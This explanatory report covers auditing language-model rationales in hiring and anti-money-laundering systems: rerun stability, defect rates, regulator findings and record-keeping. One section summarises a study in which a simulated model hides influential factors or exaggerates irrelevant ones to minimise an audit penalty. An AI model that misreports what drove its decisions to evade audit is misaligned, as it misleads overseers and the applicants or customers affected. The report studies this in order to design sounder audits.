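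The variance of a yes-or-no result with approval rate *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which here is 0.219. Differences between the rationales account for 0.55 × 0.45 × (0.9 − 0.4)², or 0.062. The remaining 0.157 comes from the judge giving different verdicts on the same text. A bank that responded to a third of its reviews failing by stabilising the rationales would be addressing the smaller source of variation.

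To separate the two, a tester has to save each rationale and submit the identical text to the judge several times. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) submits each saved response five times. It also compares the judge's verdicts under strict, neutral and lenient rules, and checks whether the judge's criticisms agree with its verdict.

### What professionals do with explanations

No published study appears to have tested whether auditors or bank examiners can tell a correct model-written reason from a false one. The closest evidence comes from people who work with the reasons earlier in the process, such as fraud analysts, investigators and recruiters.

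*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) reports the most careful of these experiments. Professional fraud analysts reviewed real purchases from an online retailer. They saw some with only the transaction data, some with a model's score added, and some with both the score and an explanation from SHAP, LIME or a third attribution method. The researchers made some explanations random or irrelevant so they could check whether a real explanation helped more than one that only looked real.

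The later study found no evidence that the explanations improved the analysts' decisions. An earlier study with the same analysts had reported a gain in accuracy, but half of its transactions were fraudulent, compared with 15% in the analysts' normal work, and it counted a $10 mistake the same as a $1,000 one. With only three analysts, the later study could easily have missed a benefit that others would get.

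Explanations can improve people's opinion of a system without improving their understanding of it. Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, showed 410 HR managers in Germany a dashboard that ranked job applicants, first without an explanation and then with one of three kinds. All three kinds raised the managers' ratings of the dashboard for qualities such as trustworthiness and usefulness, but most groups did no better on five factual questions about what the dashboard showed.

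Managers who knew little about AI averaged 2.36 correct answers, down from 2.93, when the explanation described what would have changed the ranking. Managers who rated their own knowledge of AI highly and saw a list of important features improved from 1.98 to 3.35. Their starting score was unusually low, so some of the gain may be regression to the mean.

Studies of anti-money-laundering staff have mostly asked whether they like the explanations:

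- *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026) asked 24 professionals to compare a list of features with a written account of the same cryptocurrency transaction. They preferred the written account on every measure, including trust and clarity. The reported statistics look unreliable, because one result given as p < .001 works out at roughly .03 for 24 people.
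- In *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), six investigators at a financial technology company rated SAR narratives that a model had drafted, and gave them 70% for completeness.
- *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports on a month of live use by three analysts, who felt that the narratives gave "clear guidance" on why an alert was high-risk.

These results don't measure how often the staff would have accepted a convincing narrative that was wrong. Investigators may be right to find a narrative clear, but a fluent false one can also be clear.

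Figures on how often recruiters agree with a model have a similar weakness. In *Building Interpretable Feature Representations for Resume-Vacancy Matching by Distilling Production LLM Signals* (2026), recruiters recorded 927 judgments about how well applicants fitted a job, and 924 matched those of the language model that had labelled the system's training data. But the recruiters had seen the system's prediction before recording their judgments, and the paper cautions that this isn't a measure of blinded accuracy. Dana's recruiter likewise read "limited evidence of automated testing" before skimming her résumé.

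Explanations don't always persuade professionals. The experts in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) looked at the explanations and liked them, but accepted the system's recommendations about as often as before. Crime analysts in *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) often checked the AI's suggestions with their older methods, much like an investigator who phones the grocer.

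*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, describes an experiment that would compare recruiters working alone, recruiters who see only the AI's prediction, and recruiters who also see a rationale linked to evidence. To measure false acceptance, the researchers would need to include some rationales they knew to be wrong.

### How often people disagree

People would be a poor standard for stable reasons if they disagreed just as much, and they disagree a lot on hiring decisions. In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025), three annotators judged whether candidates matched jobs in 61 cases, and all three agreed on only 25. In the other 36, one of the three pairs agreed. By the pairwise measure used for Sam's rationales, agreement was (25 + 36/3)/61, or 0.61. Fleiss' kappa, which adjusts for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.167. Both figures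 measure agreement on the decision, before anyone had asked for reasons.

The closest evidence on reasons comes from language tests in which people decide whether a statement follows from given information. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) found that people gave the same answer for very different reasons in about 13% of the items. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) found that people who reason alike tend to give the same answer, but that a shared answer is a weaker sign of similar reasoning. Two investigators who both escalate the grocer's alert may therefore have quite different reasons for doing so.

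The same person can also give different reasons for the same answer. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) had the same annotators judge statements against a text and against an image. In 391 pairs of judgments, the annotator gave the same answer both times and the researchers could classify the reasons. The reason changed in 157 of those pairs (40%). The rate is probably much lower for a recruiter who rereads a résumé, because the study changed the form of the evidence and the researchers had picked items on which the pattern of disagreement shifted.

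Nobody seems to have published how often two investigators give different reasons for the same alert, or two recruiters for the same rejection. An employer could measure how often its recruiters disagree by having them review the same rejected applicants and independently choose a principal reason for each from the model's list of codes.

The employer should also ask each recruiter to repeat the exercise some months later, to measure how often she agrees with her own earlier choice. Suppose two recruiters agree on the principal reason 60% of the time, but each agrees with her own earlier choice 85% of the time. The model's 0.47 for Sam would compare reasonably well with the first figure but badly with the second. The employer has some grounds for citing the 60%, since Sam would have got whichever recruiter was free that day. But the 85% is the right comparison for judging whether the system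 has a settled reason for rejecting him, because rerunning one model is like asking one recruiter twice.

### Whether a reason has to be the true cause

All these reviewers are judging an account of the decision, which may not describe what drove it. *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) argues that such an account is still worth judging. It starts from a theory of accountability in which someone explains their conduct to a forum, such as a regulator or court, that can ask questions and pass judgment. The forum judges the explanation because it can't observe the person's thinking. The paper proposes treating an AI system the same way, as a "proxy actor" whose rationale is testimony. It presents this as an auditing method and doesn't hold the system morally responsible.

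Their experiment gives some support to the idea that a rationale can be informative even if the model wrote it after the fact. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on examples that break social norms about fairness and cheating, then had it choose between actions in moral dilemmas. Two of the researchers classified the rationales without knowing which version had written them. The original model mostly cited safety rules or moral principles. After fine-tuning, 85% of its rationales appealed to self-interest, such as protecting someone's reputation. An auditor could have learned something about the training from the rationales alone.

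The rationales also depended heavily on the prompt. When the researchers added an instruction favouring honesty and fairness, every version of the Llama model, even the one trained to break norms, cited moral principles every time. An auditor who sees principled reasons may therefore be learning more about the prompt than about the model. Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledge that a rationale may not fully capture the model's internal state.

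In hiring, the public account has practical uses. If the employer stands by "limited evidence of automated testing", a reviewer can check that claim against Dana's résumé and other applicants' files without looking inside the model. The reviewer would check a recruiter's stated reason in the same way, since the recruiter's thoughts can't be inspected either.

Someone who thinks only faithful reasons count would point to Dana's graduation date. Suppose her testing experience is limited, but the model marked her down because of the date. A reviewer who read her file would find support for the stated reason, yet the employer would still have rejected her because of her age. Comparing her with other applicants could reveal the problem, but only if the employer has files from enough younger people with equally little testing experience.

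This objection seems decisive when the score effectively determines the decision, as Dana's 52 may have. It is weaker when a person investigates the case. An investigator who questions the grocer and disbelieves him has her own reasons, so her report could be sound even if the model recommended escalation because of the shop's postcode. The bank would still need to know about the postcode, because the model may be failing to flag grocers with the same deposits in other parts of town.

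Unstable reasons can still do harm under the public view. Testimony is useful to a forum because the witness can be held to it. If the model gives Sam's employment gap as its reason in one run and his missing certificate in the next, the employer has to go back to the résumé and the hiring rules to decide which account to defend.

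## How a review can fail a system that meets its accuracy threshold

An auditor who reruns a system and sees its reasons change has to decide whether the change is a defect, how common such defects are, and which rule they break. The audit below uses invented numbers. One auditor works at Dana's employer and another at the grocer's bank, and they get identical results so that the two cases are easier to compare.

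### Drawing and rerunning the sample

Each organisation requires its system to get at least 90% of decisions right. On 1,000 past cases with known answers, each system got 950 right, or 95%. Both auditors recalculate the score and agree with it.

The employer's auditor then draws 60 of last year's flags at random, before reading any rationales. If she picked the ones that looked odd, she would find more problems but couldn't estimate how common they are. She retrieves the exact text the model received for each flag and runs it five more times with the same model version and settings. All 300 reruns produce a flag, so she has no changed decisions to set aside.

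For 18 of the 60 flags (30%), at least one rerun produces a different principal reason from the stored one. Because the sample is small, the true figure could plausibly be between about 20% and 43% (the 95% interval).

The figure also depends on the number of reruns. If the model repeats an applicant's stored reason 90% of the time, there is a 59% chance that five reruns will all match it and a 12% chance that 20 will. An auditor who ran each case 20 times instead of five would therefore report a higher percentage of cases with changed reasons for the same system, so she has to state the number of reruns in her report.

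### Sorting the changes by seriousness

The auditor ignores differences in wording and sorts the 18 real changes by comparing each reason with the record and the decision. If a flag fits more than one row of the table, she puts it in the lowest of those rows.

| What she finds | Example at the employer | Example at the bank | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two reasons, both supported by the record | An employment gap on one run, a missing certificate on another | Deposits just below $10,000 on one run, a high volume of cash on another | 9 |
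| A reason absent from the record | "No SQL experience", when the résumé lists SQL under two jobs | Transfers abroad that don't appear in the account records | 6 |
| A reason that contradicts the decision | "Meets all requirements", with a rejection | "The insurance limit explains the deposits", with a recommendation to escalate | 3 |

Only the six unsupported reasons and the three contradictions are defects, so the defect rate is 9 of 60, or 15%, with an interval of about 8% to 26%. The nine flags with two supported reasons resemble Sam's case. They belong in the report as an observation, because the employer may have to choose one reason for a letter, but counting them as errors would double the defect rate.

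An unsupported reason may do more harm than one that contradicts the decision, even though the contradiction looks worse. Anyone who reads "Meets all requirements" beside a rejection can see that something is wrong, but a recruiter in a hurry could easily believe an unsupported reason such as "No SQL experience".

Dana's file is a close call. Her stored reason is limited testing experience, which her résumé supports, but one rerun gives "Limited backend experience." The employer asked for backend experience without specifying how much, and she has four years. The auditor decides that nothing in the résumé or the rules makes four years "limited", and counts the flag among the six. The employer could reasonably disagree, and if the auditor accepted its view, the rate would fall to 8 of 60. A second auditor should therefore sort the 18 flags independently, and the report should give the number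 of disagreements.

The auditor also has to read the other 42 files, because a reason can be the same on every run and still be wrong. In this example, she finds no defects in them. If she had skipped those files, she could report only that at least 9 of the 60 flags were defective.

### Defective flags and defective rationales

The auditor now has six rationales for each of the 60 flags, one stored and five new, or 360 in all. Suppose that 12 are defective, 2 stored and 10 new, and that they fall on 9 flags. Then 15% of the flags have at least one defective rationale, but only 3.3% of the rationales are defective.

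Management will prefer the lower figure, about 3.3%, and it is the right one for estimating how many files contain a defective reason. If the employer rejects 10,000 people a year, about 330 of their files will. The 15% figure is more relevant if a lawyer or regulator might rerun a file several times and look for the worst result. Both figures are correct, but a report that gives only one could mislead its readers.

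The two defective stored rationales need attention first, because a recruiter read them before rejecting someone. The other seven applicants, including Dana, have a sound reason on file. But the same process produced Dana's reason and the defective ones, so it may produce a defective one for the next applicant, even though the employer can fairly object that nothing has gone wrong in her case.

### How the finding would read

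Internal auditors usually state the rule, what they found, its cause, its effect and what management should do. The employer's finding might read:

The system met its accuracy threshold, but company procedure also requires the application to support the reason for each rejection. We reran 60 rejections five times each. For 9 of them (15%; 95% interval 8% to 26%), the system gave at least one reason that the application did not support or that contradicted the rejection. Two of these reasons were already on file. One rerun gave "Limited backend experience" for an applicant with four years of backend work. The company tested the system's decisions before launch but not its reasons. Staff who generate a new reason after a complaint could send an applicant a false one. Management should correct the two files and test the reasons before the next hiring round.

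The auditor bases this finding on the company's own procedure, because most private employers in the United States have no general duty to give an applicant a reason. She might add that a changed reason can be evidence of pretext in a discrimination case, but this is a risk rather than a breach. In Vienna, she could also cite the GDPR if the employer had sent an applicant an explanation that didn't match how the system produced the score.

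The bank's finding has the same structure but a different effect:

> Bank procedure requires the file to support the reason for each escalation. For 9 of 60 escalated alerts (15%; 95% interval 8% to 26%), the system gave at least one reason that the file did not support or that contradicted the escalation. In one rerun, the system recommended escalating an alert about a grocer even though it gave his insurance limit as the explanation for his deposits. The bank tested the system's recommendations but not its reasons. Investigators start their reports from the system's reasons, so an error could reach law enforcement. Management should review the two reports that followed defective reasons and test the reasons before the next model update.

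The grocer's contradictory rationale may be the most useful of the six in his file. It shows that the model can find the insurance note, so an investigator should ask why the stored rationale left it out. The note is directly relevant to the grocer's purpose, which determines whether the bank has to report him.

### When the same numbers lead to no finding

Suppose a second bank uses the same system and gets the same results, but has no written rule about rationales. Its auditor has no procedure to cite, and SR 26-2, the federal guidance on models, doesn't provide grounds for a finding. A bank examiner would therefore have to show a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. If the investigators reached their own conclusions from the account records and wrote accurate reports, 9 defective flags out of 60 aren't enough to establish either one.

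The bank's auditor might do better to write about the missing test than about the 15%. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the full text of SR 26-2, describes internal audit's usual role as judging whether a bank's model risk management is "rigorous and effective", not repeating that work. An auditor who applied the same idea to a language model could report that investigators rely on its reasons and that nobody at the bank has checked them. The auditor could make that finding without agreement on an acceptable defect rate and use the results for the 60 flags as an illustration.

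### Cleared cases and borderline cases

A sample of flagged cases can't reveal problems with the cases the system clears. In money-laundering work, the cleared cases may matter more, because nobody is likely to look at them again.

Suppose the bank's system escalated 400 alerts last year and recommended dismissing 3,600. The auditor draws 60 from each group and finds defects in 9 of the escalations (15%) and 3 of the dismissals (5%). Simply adding the samples together gives 12 of 120, or 10%. But she sampled the escalations nine times as heavily, so she has to weight each rate by the size of its group:

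(400 × 0.15 + 3,600 × 0.05) / 4,000 = (60 + 180) / 4,000 = 6%

Dismissals have the lower defect rate but account for 180 of the estimated 240 defects. If the bank kept no written reasons for them, as US rules allow, the auditor can still run the model on those alerts, but she can't tell what the investigators read at the time.

At the employer, a sample of cleared applicants would also let the auditor check whether anyone passed with as little testing experience as Dana.

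Borderline cases need a separate sample, because a small change in how the model weighs a fact can reverse a decision close to the cutoff. If 5% of rejections score within five points of the cutoff, a random sample of 60 will contain about three of them. The auditor could draw 20 more from that group and report them separately. She should still test other cases, because the SHAP results from Hwang and colleagues show that explanations of confident predictions can be unstable too.

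### Factors the rationale never mentions

If the rationale for Dana cites testing, an auditor will naturally add evidence of testing to Dana's résumé and run it again. The auditor has no obvious reason to change the graduation date, because no rationale mentions it. Checking only the factors a rationale mentions can miss hidden ones and can reward a system for leaving them out.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, analyse this problem mathematically. (They are not the Workday researchers.) In their set-up, a model answers a question and rates how much each factor in the question influenced its answer, from 0 to 1. A checker then replaces a factor several times and counts how often the answer changes. If *p* is the model's rating, Δ is the true rate at which the answer changes, and *n* is the number of replacements, the model's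 expected penalty for a checked factor is:

(p − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/n

An honest rating has p = Δ, so (p − Δ)² is zero. The model's expected penalty still includes Δ(1 − Δ)/n, because a few replacements give only a rough estimate of Δ.

Suppose that replacing a factor changes the answer half the time and that the checker makes three replacements. An honest rating of 0.5 then incurs an average penalty of 0.25/3, or about 0.08, each time the checker tests that factor. If the checker tests factors in proportion to their ratings, the model can avoid both the test and the penalty by rating this factor 0. If the checker chooses factors without regard to the ratings, a rating of 0 incurs an average penalty of 0.25 + 0.08, or 0.33, each time this factor is tested, so the honest rating has the lower penalty.

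The researchers also considered giving the model extra reward for each factor that it reports and the checker tests. The model could then increase its reward by exaggerating the influence of factors that had none. They got better results by reserving a fixed share of the checks for factors chosen regardless of the ratings and using the ratings to guide the rest. The total number of checks stays the same, but any factor can be checked.

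To test this, Zhang and colleagues asked five models, three from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from DeepSeek, 800 questions each. They measured how much each factor actually influenced the models' answers, then calculated how a simulated agent would rate the factors to minimize its penalty. When the ratings determined the checks, the agent hid 36.9% of all factors. When the checker made 10% of the checks independently of the ratings, about 98% of the ratings were honest. When it made all the checks independently, every rating was honest.

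With the bonus in place, the agent exaggerated 63.1% of the factors. The researchers describe these as having no influence, so the remaining 36.9% probably includes almost every factor that mattered.

When the five models were given a list of possible ratings with the expected reward for each, they nearly always left factors out if the ratings determined the checks and gave honest ratings if they didn't. When the researchers described the rule without listing the rewards, the models adapted much less. A screening model is therefore unlikely to infer on its own that omitting factors would increase its reward. But a supplier that adjusts its prompts until the system passes its audits could end up with the same omissions, perhaps without noticing.

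The 10% figure doesn't apply to every question. If a question has five factors and each changes the answer half the time, the researchers' formula requires a reserved share above 25% before honest ratings do better than rating every factor 0. Their proof compares honest ratings only with hiding every factor, and they tested partial omissions by simulation.

One of the study's examples shows how hard it can be to interpret a check on a hidden factor. A question described an interview in which Helen did badly on the maths and John did well, and asked who was good at maths. The model answered John and gave gender a rating of 0, although changing the identities changed the answer. The new answer may have been correct, even though the change looks like concealed bias. The study's edits for these questions swapped attributes between the two people, and if the edit swapped their names, Helen became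 the one who did well and the answer should have changed.

An auditor who followed the 10% rule with one check per flag would reserve 6 of her 60 checks for factors that the rationale doesn't mention. That might discourage omissions, but it is a poor way to find them. Suppose Dana's employer has ten unmentioned factors, and one of them, the graduation date, decides the outcome in 10% of rejections. Six random checks have about a 6% chance of catching it. Changing the graduation date in all 60 files would catch it almost every time. An auditor should therefore deliberately test the factors with legal consequences, such as signs of age or illness, and use random checks for the rest. Zhang and colleagues likewise suggest giving more weight to factors that are critical to safety or that past reports have often left out.

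### Findings that regulators have made

No published finding appears to be based on a model giving different reasons when rerun, and none appears to concern a model's reasons in hiring. The closest examples concern a bank that reported similar transactions inconsistently and lenders that couldn't show their stated reasons were true.

De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, fined the online bank bunq €2.6 million in May 2025. According to DNB's *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025), bunq couldn't show why it had reported transactions in one case but not in others with similar characteristics. Among other failings, bunq had barely investigated some alerts or had not investigated them at all. DNB criticised the bank's handling of alerts, not a model's explanations, and concluded that bunq might have missed unusual transactions or reported them late.

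DNB's *Beslissing op bezwaar* (2025), its decision on bunq's objection, describes how DNB chose 26 customers, later added six whom bunq had accepted more recently, and asked bunq to choose another four. Nearly all of the first files DNB assessed lacked information, including the reasons for alerts and for closing them. DNB based the fine on four files. bunq argued that these weren't representative and that poor record-keeping didn't breach the duty to monitor customers. DNB rejected the objection in October 2025, and bunq appealed the following month.

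In July 2026 DNB fined ABN AMRO €8.5 million for structural shortcomings in its monitoring of some high-risk customers, and illustrated them with five files (DNB, 2026). A supervisor can evidently make its case with a few serious examples, so the two defective stored rationales in the invented audit might matter more to a regulator than the 15%.

Credit regulators have come closer to judging a model's reasons, because US lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, and those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender used. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) reports on examinations of car lenders, some of whose models used more than a thousand variables. The lenders had not validated that their methods for choosing reasons produced accurate results, and examiners told them to test and validate those methods. A method that gives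 one applicant different principal reasons on different runs would be hard to validate, though the bureau doesn't mention reruns.

A lender can also give consistent reasons that are false. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, in its *Assurance of Discontinuance* with the student lender Earnest, alleged that staff had to pick reasons from a drop-down menu and picked another when the real one was sometimes missing. Earnest later used a model to generate reasons. When that model failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the scoring model had refused the loan, "without insight" into the cause. Earnest denied the allegations and agreed to pay $2.5 million. An auditor could likewise find perfect agreement on a false reason if the list of reason codes lacks the true one.

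In Germany, Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined a financial company €492,000 after it automatically refused credit cards to several customers with good credit. According to HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), the company didn't adequately meet its duty to explain the refusals when customers asked. A British auditor could use industry guidance on money laundering, under which firms should understand an automated monitoring system's rationale and the reasons for its alerts. Penningtons' *Recent FCA financial crime enforcement actions* mentions this guidance in its account of a £16.7 million penalty against Metro Bank. That case concerned how the bank set up, ran and oversaw its monitoring system, so it supports a finding about the grocer's rationale only indirectly.

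### Who sets the tolerance

No regulator appears to have published a maximum rate of unsupported or contradictory reasons, so the organisation usually has to choose one. For the models that SR 26-2 covers, the Federal Reserve refers to a bank's own "established performance thresholds" and suggests no figures. If the bank hasn't chosen a maximum rate, its auditor has to, and two auditors may choose different ones.

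The FDIC's inspector general (FDIC OIG, 2022) warned that regional offices might apply their own interpretations of when to end formal orders against banks over money-laundering controls. Similar banks could then be treated differently depending on where they were and who examined them. Without an agreed tolerance for flaws in a model's reasons, examiners could easily judge similar systems differently too.

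The choice of tolerance can decide the outcome of the invented audit. At 5%, the system fails, because the whole interval of 8% to 26% lies above the limit. At 10%, the result is uncertain. If the true rate were exactly 10%, a sample of 60 would contain nine or more defects about one time in seven. If the sample were four times as large and the observed defect rate were still 15%, the interval would narrow to between 11% and 20%, enough to show that the system exceeds the 10% limit. But the auditor would have to read 240 files and do 1,200 reruns.

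A sample can't prove that a system meets a tolerance of zero for contradictions. Even if the auditor had found no defects in 60 flags, the true rate could be as high as about 5%. To be reasonably confident that it was below 1%, she would need about 300 flags with no defects. An organisation could instead require that every defect in a stored rationale be corrected, and set a numerical limit only for defects that appear in reruns.

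The organisation should choose its limits and the number of reruns before the test, because a manager who has already seen a result of 15% may justify a limit of 20% so that the system passes. It could base the limits partly on how well people do the same job. If recruiters working without the model gave an unsupported or contradictory reason in 5% of rejections, Dana's employer could fairly call the model's 3.3% an improvement. To measure the recruiters' rate, the auditor would have to check a sample of their reasons as strictly as the model's.

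## How to build and maintain rationales that survive review

After a failed review, an employer will probably gain more by changing which part of the system produces the reasons than by instructing its model to write better ones.

### Four designs

| Design | Stability | Faithfulness | Main cost | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple scoring model with reason codes | Better | Better | May miss complicated patterns | Whether the inputs are right |
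| Predictive model with attributions turned into text | Better if the calculation is exact | Better, within the limits of the attribution method | Someone has to check the text | How to divide credit between related inputs |
| Language model with a fixed list of reasons | Better | No better | Someone has to maintain the list | Whether the chosen reason drove the decision |
| Free text from a language model | No better | No better | Reviewers have to read and code every rationale | Nearly everything |

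A simple scoring model gives each requirement a fixed number of points and reports the one on which the applicant lost the most. The reason comes straight from the calculation, so it is faithful, and the same inputs always produce it. Dana scored 52 out of 100. If testing was her only weakness, she lost 48 points for it. With a scoring model, the employer would have had to choose that weight openly and might have chosen a lower one.

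But something still has to turn Dana's résumé into the rating "automated testing: limited". If a language model does this and rates her testing "adequate" on the next run, both her score and the reason can change. A reviewer can at least check the rating against one line of the résumé. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes simple models as fully auditable but lists their limited capacity for complex signals as a drawback.

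Fixed rules can supply reasons in a similar way. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) proposes that when a formal rule blocks an AI system's action, software should translate that rule directly into the explanation. This would suit a rule against unexplained gaps of more than a year. It wouldn't help with the grocer, because no formal rule can settle whether he meant to evade the reporting limit.

OCBC, a bank in Singapore, turns attributions into text to help find money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* describes the system. A model built from decision trees scores customers on 280 inputs, an exact version of SHAP finds the ten that contributed most to the score, and a language model writes them up as red flags in a fixed format. Analysts confirmed 89% of the alerts as mules, compared with 61% under the bank's old rules. But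 they could see the narratives, so persuasive text may have contributed to the 89%.

The exact calculation avoids the random sampling that makes other SHAP explanations vary, but the language model can still misreport the result. OCBC tried three models on 20 alerts, and evaluators scored their factual accuracy at 4.20, 3.65 and 2.55 out of 5. The models exaggerated contributions, occasionally by a factor of ten, and misread the ratio of money coming in to money going out. Ordinary code could insert the numbers, so that the language model writes only the words around them.

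A faithful reason can also reveal something uncomfortable about the model. The customer's age contributed more to OCBC's scores, on average, than any other input, and older customers tended to score as riskier. Without the attributions, the bank's researchers might not have known how much age affected the scores. They acknowledge that it needs explicit governance.

The language model shouldn't have to rank the inputs by importance itself. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, asked three language models to list the inputs that mattered most to two credit models. The language models almost always returned the right inputs when they were given the correct ranking, but their lists generally matched it poorly when they weren't.

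A fixed list of reasons mainly improves stability, as the tests at BNY showed. Khatchadourian and Franco found something similar with other structured output. With a little randomness allowed, database queries stayed identical from run to run, but only 25% to 75% of answers drawn from documents did. But a model can still pick the same wrong reason from the list every time. The list also needs an entry for "another reason", with space to explain it, so nobody has to choose a false reason when the true one is missing.

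The employer could get both stability and faithfulness by combining the list with a scoring model. The language model would rate the applicant on each requirement from fixed options and quote the résumé line that supports the rating. Ordinary code would then calculate the score, the decision and the reason. The reason would be faithful to the calculation, but the ratings could still depend on something improper, such as Dana's graduation date, so the employer would have to keep testing for that.

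Free text is the weakest choice for an official reason. On financial data, *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) found that models' own accounts of which inputs mattered diverged from their SHAP values. But free text can include facts that no list of codes covers, such as the clerk's note about the grocer's insurance, so the bank could keep it alongside the reason code as a supplement. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, analyses the needs of six groups who use explanations, most of them non-technical. The bank could also use free text to word the reason differently for each group, provided that every version starts from the same stored code.

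### Why repeatable text may still be false

Setting the temperature to zero takes a few seconds, but it hides inconsistency in the model's reasons without resolving it. If the model is only slightly more likely to cite testing than backend experience as the reason for Dana's score, it will cite testing nearly every time at temperature zero. An auditor who reruns her résumé then can't see how close the two reasons were. The setting also doesn't show that testing lowered her score.

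Caching has the same weakness because it returns the first answer, including any mistakes, whenever the same résumé comes in. An auditor should turn off the cache before testing stability.

Rerunning a prompt may not reproduce the original answer, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines gave a large model the same prompt about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the engineers made the order of additions independent of the batch size, all 1,000 responses matched. In a separate speed test, this fix raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds. It doesn't guarantee the same text on different hardware or software versions.

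A demonstration under one server load may not hold under another. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports running one prompt at temperature zero, alone and in batches of several sizes. The output from a batch of 8 differed from the solo output at the 58th token, but the outputs from batches of 32 and 128 matched the solo output.

The format used to store a model's numbers can also change the text it produces. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared two common 16-bit formats that round differently, using fairly small models at temperature zero. Repeated runs in one format matched exactly, but 49% to 100% of prompts produced different text in the other. With one model, switching formats changed whether the final answer was right on 19% of maths problems. An auditor who reruns Dana's résumé on a test server that uses a different format could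 therefore get a different rationale from the same model.

Du and colleagues reduced the problem by recalculating the model's last step more precisely whenever the top two tokens were nearly tied. On one type of graphics processor, the method raised the rate of exact matches by 22 to 36 percentage points, but it stopped helping in batches of eight or more.

Requiring a word-for-word match is too strict. When one of the models wrote computer programs in both formats, only 26.2% matched token for token, but 97.6% had the same outcome when the researchers ran them. Comparing reason codes avoids flagging rationales that differ only in wording.

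### What to save at the time of the decision

No model setting guarantees that a bank can recreate a rationale, so the bank has to save the original and enough of the surrounding facts to make sense of it.

| Item | What the bank would save for the grocer |
|---|---|
| Input snapshot | The exact text the model received, including the customer's file as it stood that day and the results of any lookups |
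| Model version and settings | The supplier's version number, the temperature and, if known, the hardware and number format |
| Prompt version | The full instructions |
| Rule and policy version | The limits in the cash filter and the escalation policy in force |
| Rationale | The model's complete output and the reason code |
| Evidence identifiers | T3 for the deposits, K2 for the clerk's note |
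| Human changes | What the investigator added, deleted or rejected, and when |
| Final decision | Who made it, and the reason they relied on |

*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) shows how easily such a record can fail. The study used logs from 2,957 runs of AI systems on invented compliance alerts and data errors. In cases where the decision varied between runs, the logging software had rewritten the records and left the lookup results blank, so nobody could check the evidence in the cases that most needed checking. When the software couldn't find a decision in an answer, it filled in a default without marking it as one. For one supplier's models, the logs showed a temperature of zero, although the software had never sent that setting.

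Lookups belong in the record because a system can reach the same decision in different ways. In the data-error cases, one model made the same decision on every run 84% of the time, but used the same tools in the same order only 26% of the time. In one case, it quarantined a record with a negative price on all three runs but called for escalation to a person on only one. If the bank's model opened the clerk's note on one run and skipped it on the next, a reviewer couldn't tell from the recommendation alone.

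An auditor who reruns the alert should normally supply the saved lookup results, because the grocer's file may have changed since the first run. She also needs a rule for handling any lookup the model didn't request the first time. Some systems save only a hash, a short fingerprint of each file. A hash can show that a file has changed but not what it used to contain, so the bank has to keep the text as well.

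The investigator should add her own reasons to the file without removing the model's. Suppose she called the grocer, who couldn't produce the insurance policy, and she noted this in the file. A later reviewer could see that her report rests partly on her own work.

An organisation should label any reason generated afterwards, because that text can't have influenced the decision. A label for Dana's file might read: "Generated on October 9 to answer a complaint. The recruiter did not see this text before rejecting the application on March 9." The label should also give the model version. If the employer never saved the original reason, it should say so and include whatever the recruiter remembers of her own reasoning. The later text can still be useful for testing the system.

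### Testing an update before release

An update can improve a system's decisions and make its reasons worse. A release test looks for this by running the old and new versions on a fixed set of past cases:

1. Choose ordinary cases, borderline ones, and some in which the reason ought to change, such as the grocer's file with and without the insurance note.
2. Set limits on changed decisions, changed principal reasons and unsupported reasons before seeing any results.
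3. Run the old version twice, to measure its ordinary variation, and then run the new one.
4. Compare all the decisions, and compare reason codes wherever both versions flag the case.
5. Have people read the differences without knowing which version wrote which reason.

The second run of the old version matters because, as Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty point out, software tests often rely on the false assumption that a model gives the same output for the same input at temperature zero.

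The test has to cover the entire system. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports that a fixed model's compliance with banking conduct rules changed when the software around the model changed. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) argues that banks should validate the data, document retrieval and controls together with the model. Dana's employer should therefore test a new file converter as carefully as a new model.

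Suppose the employer tests an update on 1,000 past applications. The old version gets 920 decisions right and the new one gets 940. The new version corrects 30 old mistakes and makes 10 new ones, so 40 decisions change. Both versions reject 400 of the applicants, and they give the same principal reason for 280 of them.

| Measure | Limit set beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | At least 900 | 940 |
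| Changed decisions | At most 50 | 40 |
| Same principal reason, among the 400 | At least 85% | 70% |
| Newly unsupported reasons, among the 400 | At most 2% | 4.5% |

Two runs of the old version matched on 92% of these 400 reasons, so ordinary variation between runs would explain about 32 of the 120 changes. Recruiters then read all 120 and found that the résumé supported both reasons in 60 cases, only the new reason in 42, and only the old one in 18.

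The update therefore looks better than the 70% suggests, since it removes 42 unsupported reasons and introduces 18. The recruiters should also read a sample of the 280 unchanged reasons, in case both versions make the same mistakes. The employer then has several options:

- **Fix the new version first.** If most of the 18 errors have one cause, such as overlooking certificates listed in a table, this may be quick.
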